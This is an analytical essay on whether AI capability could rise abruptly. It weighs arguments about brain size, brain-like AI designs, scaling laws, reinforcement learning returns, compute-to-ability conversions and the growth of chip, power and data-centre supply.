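A person whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would have an expected IQ of 103.6. That figure overstates the effect of brain size if good childhood nutrition improves both brain size and IQ. Men have larger brains than women on average, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams at autopsy, slightly less than average for a man.

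People differ greatly in ability for reasons other than brain size. A contributor to a discussion on the economics website Econlib concluded from this variation that a designer could reach superhuman ability just by pushing the features that vary among people beyond their natural range, for instance by multiplying the neuron count by ten. That is plausible, but a tenfold increase in neurons is a large increase in hardware, and no one knows which of the other features could be pushed as far.

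One commenter on the LessWrong post explained Einstein's ability in a way that makes a sudden jump in AI capability seem less likely. Abstract physics was of little use to our ancestors, so evolution never adjusted most brains for it, although small changes would have been enough. Einstein's brain happened to have those changes. AI developers already tune their models for mathematics and other abstract work, which leaves fewer easy gains of this kind. A second commenter pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. This suggests that each was well tuned for a particular kind of work. Surprises are still possible, because someone could tune a fairly ordinary AI for a task that nobody had thought of.

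Another objection is that being first exaggerates a small lead, because the discoverer gets all the credit even if someone else would have made the discovery a year later. Special relativity is a fairly good example, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. Einstein's idea that light comes in packets is a weaker one. Max Planck had introduced packets of energy in 1900 to explain the light given off by hot objects, but he did not take them seriously as a description of light. Robert Millikan's experiments later confirmed Einstein's predictions, but Millikan still rejected the theory behind them. Most physicists accepted it only after 1923, so Einstein's lead was probably closer to two decades than one year.

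Even a lead of two decades measures results rather than intelligence. It shows that a modest advantage in thinking can sometimes have very large consequences, which matters if an AI is doing the thinking, but it doesn't show that the advantage would be easy to produce in a machine. Another commenter observed that if small adjustments could easily carry an AI past the level of a genius, the threshold for this jump must also lie above the systems developers have trained so far, because otherwise ordinary training would already have set it off.

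### A brain in a box

A human brain runs on 20 watts, which over thirty years comes to about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in one year. With that energy, a person can learn a language, a profession and how to do original research. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, argues that a machine could do the same with very little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that an undiscovered, more brain-like design will reach it suddenly.

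Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers, and he regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building the brain must fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design have invented farming, computers and spacecraft. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice, without any redesign of the brain.

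He contrasts this with language models, which in his view get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings a model to roughly the level of the people it copies, but gives it no obvious way to go much further. By contrast, children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented their own sign language. For a brain-like AI, Byrnes prefers the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but taking it far beyond that needs little further research. Developers of a brain-like AI could then give it more neurons, run it faster, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

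His estimates are extreme. He expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4, or under about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten such chips can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would need about 23 days to do 2 × 10²² FLOP, which roughly matches his estimate.

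Byrnes expects that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive version of this design from superintelligence, and that this step will take at most two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same step. The jump he describes would not need AI to improve itself, because the main advance would already have happened by the time AI could do that research. He is much less sure when the design will appear, and guesses 5 to 25 years.

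If such a design is possible, why has an industry that spends so heavily on AI not found it? Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. He lists some late inventions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but few people were searching hard for those. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better, because mathematicians have failed to prove that conjecture despite a million-dollar prize, and a proof could still turn out to be short. The cortex's learning algorithm is also important and still unexplained. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and they disagree. These examples answer the objection that no such design can exist, but they give little reason to expect that the last steps will be quick.

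Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety, made the most detailed case for slower progress in the discussion of Byrnes's post. Before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he expects developers to train a wasteful version in a huge data centre, probably more than a year earlier, and use it to automate much of AI research. They could also combine the new design with imitation of human text, which would bring useful results sooner and spread the change over a longer period. Language models have a simple core too, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but making them as good as they are still took many years of research.

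Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability at Go and chess. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled human to far above the best one took 30 to 300 times as much compute, with each tenfold increase adding perhaps two to four standard deviations of human ability. For general AI at the level of top experts, he expects a tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. He put the chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks at about 3%. But he gave a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

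Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate innovations. If there are twenty, researchers might find them one at a time and see gradual gains. Someone replied that people copying a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. For example, a copy of a modern steam engine may do nothing until its builder adds the last part. The reply also suggested that rats might already have all the essential mechanisms, in which case a researcher who had copied them could "just change one number" and perhaps buy more chips. This is the closest the biological argument comes to the original thought experiment, but it requires someone to reverse-engineer a rat's brain first.

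Byrnes answers that partial versions will look unimpressive beside language models and will attract little attention. He also asks what could hold a design back for hundreds of person-years once it can do things that language models cannot. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and removing that waste could take a long time. Greenblatt's answer seems more likely than Byrnes's, because most technologies work badly before they work well. But which of them is right depends on how many difficult ideas remain, and nobody will know that until those ideas have been found.

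### How much better than a brain could a machine be?

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics programming and machine learning, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that the brain is already so efficient that a self-improving AI would have little room to do better with similar resources.

Part of this dispute is about physics. Erasing one bit of information in a conventional computer takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit:

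**minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2**

In this formula k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could in principle power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the limit allows. Cannell replies that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, does something more like multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total, which needs far more energy than erasing one bit. The brain also needs energy to carry signals over long distances. Taking both into account, he thinks the brain is close to the best energy efficiency that conventional computing allows. Other writers on LessWrong disputed his physics, and one of them offered a prize for checking it.

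The Landauer limit governs the energy each operation needs, so efficient hardware would not by itself refute Byrnes's claim, which is about how few operations a good learning algorithm needs. Cannell therefore makes a separate argument about learning. He estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in its first thirty years, and observes that neural networks trained with that much compute already have much, though not all, of human intelligence. He expects human-level AI to need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, which is at least a thousand times Byrnes's figure, but the low end of his range for the brain is only about five times Byrnes's figure. Cannell adds that counting operations leaves out moving data in and out of memory, where AI chips are much weaker than their arithmetic speed suggests. A gaming card might therefore perform worse than its FLOP count implies.

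Cannell thinks intelligence comes from a fairly simple kind of learning that evolution found several times, with no secret design to discover, and that ability grows in proportion to the compute used in training. He sees humans as primates with a larger training run. Our brains are about three times as large, we take about three times as long to grow up, and a few adjustments to the design bring the total to around ten times the compute. That was enough for language, which let people share thoughts and build on them. He thinks this transition can happen only once.

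But if ten times the compute was enough to turn an ape without language into a species that could build cities, then even on this account a smooth increase in learning produced an abrupt change in ability. Cannell also grants that AI may not yet use its compute in the best way. He estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in a lifetime, while GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as much. With a similar amount of compute, a developer could train either a model the size of a brain on one lifetime of experience or a model a hundredth of that size on far more data. The larger model might know less but cope better with new problems, which is close to what Byrnes hopes nobody will build.

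The simplest objection to Cannell came from a commenter who suggested making an artificial brain the size of a factory. A bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries hundreds of passengers. At the brain's efficiency, a one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. Even if Cannell is right about both energy and learning, machines could far surpass people, but they would need more chips, electricity and training to do it, and could improve only as fast as their builders supplied these resources.

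## How much compute does each step in capability require?

Developers can predict quite accurately how much better a language model will get at its training task with more compute, but they know much less about how much that will improve its practical abilities. If every useful step took a hundred times as much compute as the last, an AI that could only buy more chips would soon run out of money and electricity. But a few factors of ten more compute might be enough for a jump in capability if slight progress on the training task brought large practical gains.

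### The first scaling laws

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its error, which researchers call the loss, depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

**loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)**

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 6, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and at a loss of 3, about 1 in 20.

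Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The error fell smoothly as the models, the data or the compute grew. A formula that relates error to these quantities is called a scaling law, and theirs for compute was

**L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050**

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. The law applies when the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more training. The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the error by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million times as much compute.

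The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. An AI that could change only the shape of its own network would therefore have gained very little.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their own exponents, since extra data lowered the error slightly faster than extra weights did. Kaplan's team reasoned that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given error. Developers followed the advice, and although OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

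### Chinchilla and the error that no model can remove

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights and concluded that model size and data should grow equally. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

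Their formula for the error has three parts:

**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second part is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training. Both shrink as the developer scales up. E is the minimum error, which remains however large the model gets because text is partly unpredictable. For example, when two words fit equally well, no amount of compute would let a model predict which one the writer chose.

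Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D. When a developer chooses the best N and D for each budget, the part of the error above the floor falls like this:

**error above the floor ∝ C^(−αβ / (α + β)) = C^(−0.154)**

Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Their published constants implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The new constants imply about 20,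 and with them a halving takes about 49 times the compute.

| Fit | What falls by half | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The whole error | About 1,000,000 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The error above the floor | About 90 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The error above the floor | About 49 times as much |

Most of the gap between a million and 49 arises because the first figure is for halving the whole error, while the second is for halving only the part above a floor. Kaplan's formula has no floor, although the team expected the error to level off eventually. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's error is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 lies above the floor, so halving that part lowers the whole error by just 4%. No amount of compute could halve the whole error, because half of 1.97 is well below the floor. At around 10²⁰ FLOP, towards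 the upper end of the range that Kaplan's team tested, the two formulas give nearly the same rate of improvement.

The conflicting advice about data had a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the error falls furthest if the rate reaches its minimum as training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took readings partway through as well as at the end. The partway readings made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Most of the team's models were also very small, and results from very small models lead to different predictions than results from larger ones.

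The mistake is a real example of a badly chosen setting that most of the industry missed for about two years. By the corrected formula, a model with the right proportions could have matched Gopher with about half the compute, but a developer can make that saving only once. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant across compute budgets because α and β are almost equal.

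The same equality means data has to grow with the square root of compute. Halving the reducible error therefore takes 49 times as much compute and about seven times as much text, and the supply of good text is limited.

These formulas also become less reliable far beyond the runs used to fit them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula fits the original results well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws. For runs far outside the fitted range, its formula's errors were about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's in one test, but only slightly smaller in another.

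### What a lower error is worth

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Kaplan's law that compute has to rise as the 20th power of accuracy, where accuracy means 1 divided by the loss. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem manageable if the compute it needed grew that fast. AI companies often present such results as steady progress because their charts use logarithmic scales, on which a millionfold increase takes up a few centimetres. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but Ord thinks they have not made it rise any less steeply with accuracy. The paradox is that scaling has produced some of the most impressive progress in the history of AI, even though the scaling laws describe so little improvement for each increase in compute.

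Ord repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is right for the whole error in Kaplan's law. But if the remaining error means only the part that a better model could remove, each halving takes 50 to 90 times as much compute under the later formulas. Ord thinks Chinchilla makes matters worse, because its curve bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart. At least part of the bend comes from the floor, the error that no model can remove, which doesn't reduce a model's useful ability.

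A 50-fold increase in compute is still large, but it improves a model enough for people to notice. According to *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the reducible error by slightly more than half. One halving is therefore roughly the difference between GPT-3, which wrote fluent but unreliable text, and GPT-4, which passed many professional exams.

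Smaller falls in error can matter too. Chinchilla's measured error on a collection of ordinary web pages was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The improvement in error was larger on some other kinds of text, including 16% on old books, so the web pages may understate how much better Chinchilla was. Even so, average error is a poor guide to usefulness, because most words in a proof, for example, are easy to predict, and a model may fail because of the few that are not.

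Small improvements in reliability can let an AI finish much longer tasks. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of ruining a task in each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a person. It will then finish about half of 70-minute tasks. If the chance falls to 0.5%, it will finish about half of tasks lasting nearly 140 minutes. Ord proposed this constant-failure-rate model, but he accepts a later analysis suggesting that the rate falls as a task goes on.

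A participant in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) pointed to two OpenAI charts in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, which could mean that the value of better models rises as fast as their cost. Ord replied that the growth in revenue may be what pays for the compute, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. His explanation seems more likely, since the company was also gaining customers for many other reasons. But he had already allowed in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that scaling might eventually produce an AI able to find better algorithms itself, which would make even very inefficient spending worthwhile.

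### Gains per factor of ten

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring usefulness than the loss does, but most become too easy within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to join them together by placing every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, without assuming anything about how ability depends on compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to nearly 40 benchmarks. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI sets the units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

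A difference of a few ECI points can matter a lot on hard problems. In Epoch AI's data, a small version of GPT-5 with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Another version, with an ECI of 142.0, solved 19%.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI describes the faster trend as linear. Ord quotes estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year while software progress has cut the compute needed to about a third each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. On these figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute brings about 13 points. Epoch AI's summary of the Rosetta Stone work gives a sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed, which would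 lower the gain to about 10 points.

A return of 10 to 13 points is half to two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This figure probably overstates the effect of training compute, because reasoning models also use far more inference compute. For models that do not reason at length, the same calculation gives only 4 to 6 points.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore went with tasks two and a half to three times as long. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, so the recent gain from each tenfold increase may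 be larger.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if compute grows more slowly, the time horizon will grow proportionally more slowly. Compute is needed for the experiments that lead to better software as well as for training, so a shortage would slow both kinds of progress. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimate that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the simple trend continued. Their model assumes that a software intelligence explosion won't happen, so it can't be used to predict whether one will. METR also expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but thinks developers will partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

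### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe pre-training, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show o1's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

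Later models seemed to fit the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 could match o3's scores with about a third as many reasoning tokens as o3 needed.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier research suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does (six rather than three), an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He attributes this partly to how little information the training signal contains. In pre-training, a model can learn something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and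 then receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

The early gains were still cheap because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggests that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

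Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts much of this but considers the figure of 10,000 unreliable because it rests on a few points read off charts that OpenAI had published without numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found another version of the charts with the numbers, which confirmed the range of compute, but the results still come from one company and mostly from mathematics.

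A better training method can also change how much capability improves with each increase in compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI notes that the method they developed improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative on similar tests. Their runs were much smaller than o1's or o3's, so the advantage might not hold at larger scales. But it is evidence against Ord's general view that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without improving the returns to scale. The curves they fitted were S-shaped, which means that gains eventually level off however much compute a developer adds.

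Inference compute has a different drawback, because users pay for it every time they ask a question. Ord found that one early reasoning model got most of its advantage from reasoning about 30 times as long. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A user who can wait a year may save a great deal, but a company trying to automate AI research as soon as possible would have to pay the higher price.

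High prices might not stop a jump if a single result were valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. A company would pay that much for a better training method, but not to answer an ordinary customer's question.

The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared in the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ord wrote in the discussion thread that he expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards, so this result doesn't refute him. He also warned that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that developers can score automatically, so benchmarks may exaggerate progress in other skills.

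### Compute in IQ points

None of these units says how an AI compares with a person. A 2026 post on LessWrong tried to fill the gap by estimating how many IQ points each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth. Its answer was about 50, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. The method has four steps:

1. As models improve, their score on a typical benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, climbing from 10% to 90% in about a year.
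2. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the climb takes about one factor of ten.
3. Psychologists find a similar curve for IQ questions. The chance that a person answers a given question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
4. If the two climbs represent the same change in ability, a factor of ten in effective compute is worth about 50 points.

At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of compute, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 900 ÷ 50 = 18 orders of magnitude. The range of 25 to 100 points gives 9 to 36. The post's guess is that better chips could provide about 5 orders of magnitude before they reach the Landauer limit, and better algorithms about 5 more. The other 8 would have to come from more chips and electricity, far more than the world could supply soon. On this account, even exponential growth in compute raises intelligence only at a steady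 rate.

One reader objected that the design of benchmarks determines the shape of their curves. Test makers don't publish benchmarks that models have already mastered, they choose the difficulty so that the test will last a while, and no score can go above 100%. The reader concluded that the curves would look much the same however quickly AI was improving. The author answered that the curves are symmetrical only when the chart shows compute on a logarithmic scale, and that the logarithmic scale is therefore the natural one for intelligence.

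The answer is not very convincing, because when compute grows tenfold every year, a curve that is symmetrical against the logarithm of compute is equally symmetrical against time. The width of the curve is a bigger problem, because the conversion depends on it. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions takes longer to master than one whose questions are all equally hard, so a test maker could change the number of IQ points per tenfold increase in compute by choosing different questions.

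More direct evidence gives a lower figure. The project TrackingAI gives models IQ tests, including one that its founder has tried to keep out of their training data. The best score on that test rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so this is also 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase. The author considers this an underestimate, because an AI can find some questions far easier than a person would and others far harder, which slows the rise in its overall score. That explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that a single IQ score describes AI poorly. At this rate, an IQ of 1,000 would require 45 to 60 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is too distant an extrapolation to mean much.

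The author later conceded that the comparison with IQ was unjustified, since the most widely used IQ scales are not logarithmic measures of ability. This leaves the more modest idea that, for models trained with current methods, multiplying effective compute seems to add to ability rather than multiply it.

### Compute in standard deviations, copies and speed

Greenblatt avoids IQ in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* and compares AI with people in the same profession. His question is what further progress would bring once AI has matched the best human researchers. He estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide all of these together:

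- three times as many copies of the AI,
- copies that each run 1.25 times as fast,
- an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations.

In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above average ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the profession's best member. Greenblatt also considered measuring ability by rank alone, with each tenfold increase in compute improving an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. He thinks this works better near the top of the human range but predicts too little progress beyond it. For example, he expects that the best Go program that could be built today would beat the best human player from a billion copies of the Earth.

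His main evidence comes from exams that many people take. He converted the percentile scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and found gains of 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, for an average of 1.2. He guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain was roughly one standard deviation for each tenfold increase. Each of OpenAI's successive reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation in programming contests and on AIME, and he thinks each used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last.

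Human brain size suggests a higher return. One standard deviation in brain volume is a difference of about 12%, so a brain ten times as large would be about 20 standard deviations above average. Greenblatt assumes that each standard deviation in volume adds 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, for a total of 6. Using the correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found, the total would be nearly 5. But nobody has a brain anywhere near ten times the normal size. Greenblatt gives this evidence little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat.

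Small differences per step add up quickly. Greenblatt's median guess is six factors of ten of software progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He starts with 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher and working at 50 times human speed. After six factors of ten, about 20 million copies would work at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people working at normal speed. Each copy would also have improved by 7.2 standard deviations, to about 6 standard deviations above the best humans in most fields.

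The weakest part of the conversion may be the claim that a single tenfold increase in compute produces all three gains. GPT-4 was larger and more expensive than GPT-3.5, so the exam results show what happened when the extra compute went into quality, and they are no reason to expect three times as many copies as well. Greenblatt calls the combination speculative and puts huge error bars on his figure for ability. Exams are also an imperfect guide to research ability, because developers can train models on similar questions, whereas a good researcher has to work on problems nobody has solved.

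On the usual IQ scale, 1.2 standard deviations would be 18 points, which is close to the TrackingAI result and about a third of the LessWrong estimate, though Greenblatt mostly compares people with others in their profession rather than with the whole population. Even the lower figure could matter a great deal in AI research, where he thinks the best scientist at a company gets far more out of its chips than the typical one. Nobody knows whether that advantage keeps growing beyond the level of the best humans, because there are no people above that level to measure.

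## How much could more hardware add, and how quickly?

Since 2020, developers have multiplied the compute behind the largest language models by about five every year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Growth rates are easier to compare as orders of magnitude:

**orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows tenfold about every 17 months. Most of the increase comes from higher spending, which Epoch AI also finds for the longer period since 2010. The cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the growth in compute.

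The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year.

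| Quantity | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.8× | 0.26 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 0.17 |

Training compute cannot outgrow the chip supply forever. Developers have managed it so far partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. A run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, or 0.55 orders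 of magnitude.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data-centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the record belonged to Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically gets about 40% of that, so the whole site could deliver about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could therefore train a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released 16 months earlier, although in practice several companies share the site.

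The next record for computing capacity at a single site will probably take longer to set. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, 14 months later, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that started now would struggle to overtake Hyperion by then. Developers could still get more computing power by training one model across several sites.

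### What sets the pace

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, SemiWiki reported. A factory started today would therefore reach full output in three to five years. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts the company's investment for the year at $60 to $64 billion, less than a tenth of what the four big buyers of computing plan to spend. TSMC may have good reason to be more cautious than these buyers, since it would have idle factories if demand fell.

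An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make this memory in large quantities. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a packaging step called CoWoS. When t.media reported that TSMC was rushing to triple its CoWoS capacity, demand for this step was growing by about 80% a year. More processors would not help a developer if the memory or the packaging ran short.

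Finished chips need electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than the Amazon site with only 946 megawatts, evidently because its chips do more work per watt. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The power available at a single site would then slightly more than double in about a year and a half, and any further growth in its computing capacity over that period would have to come from better chips.

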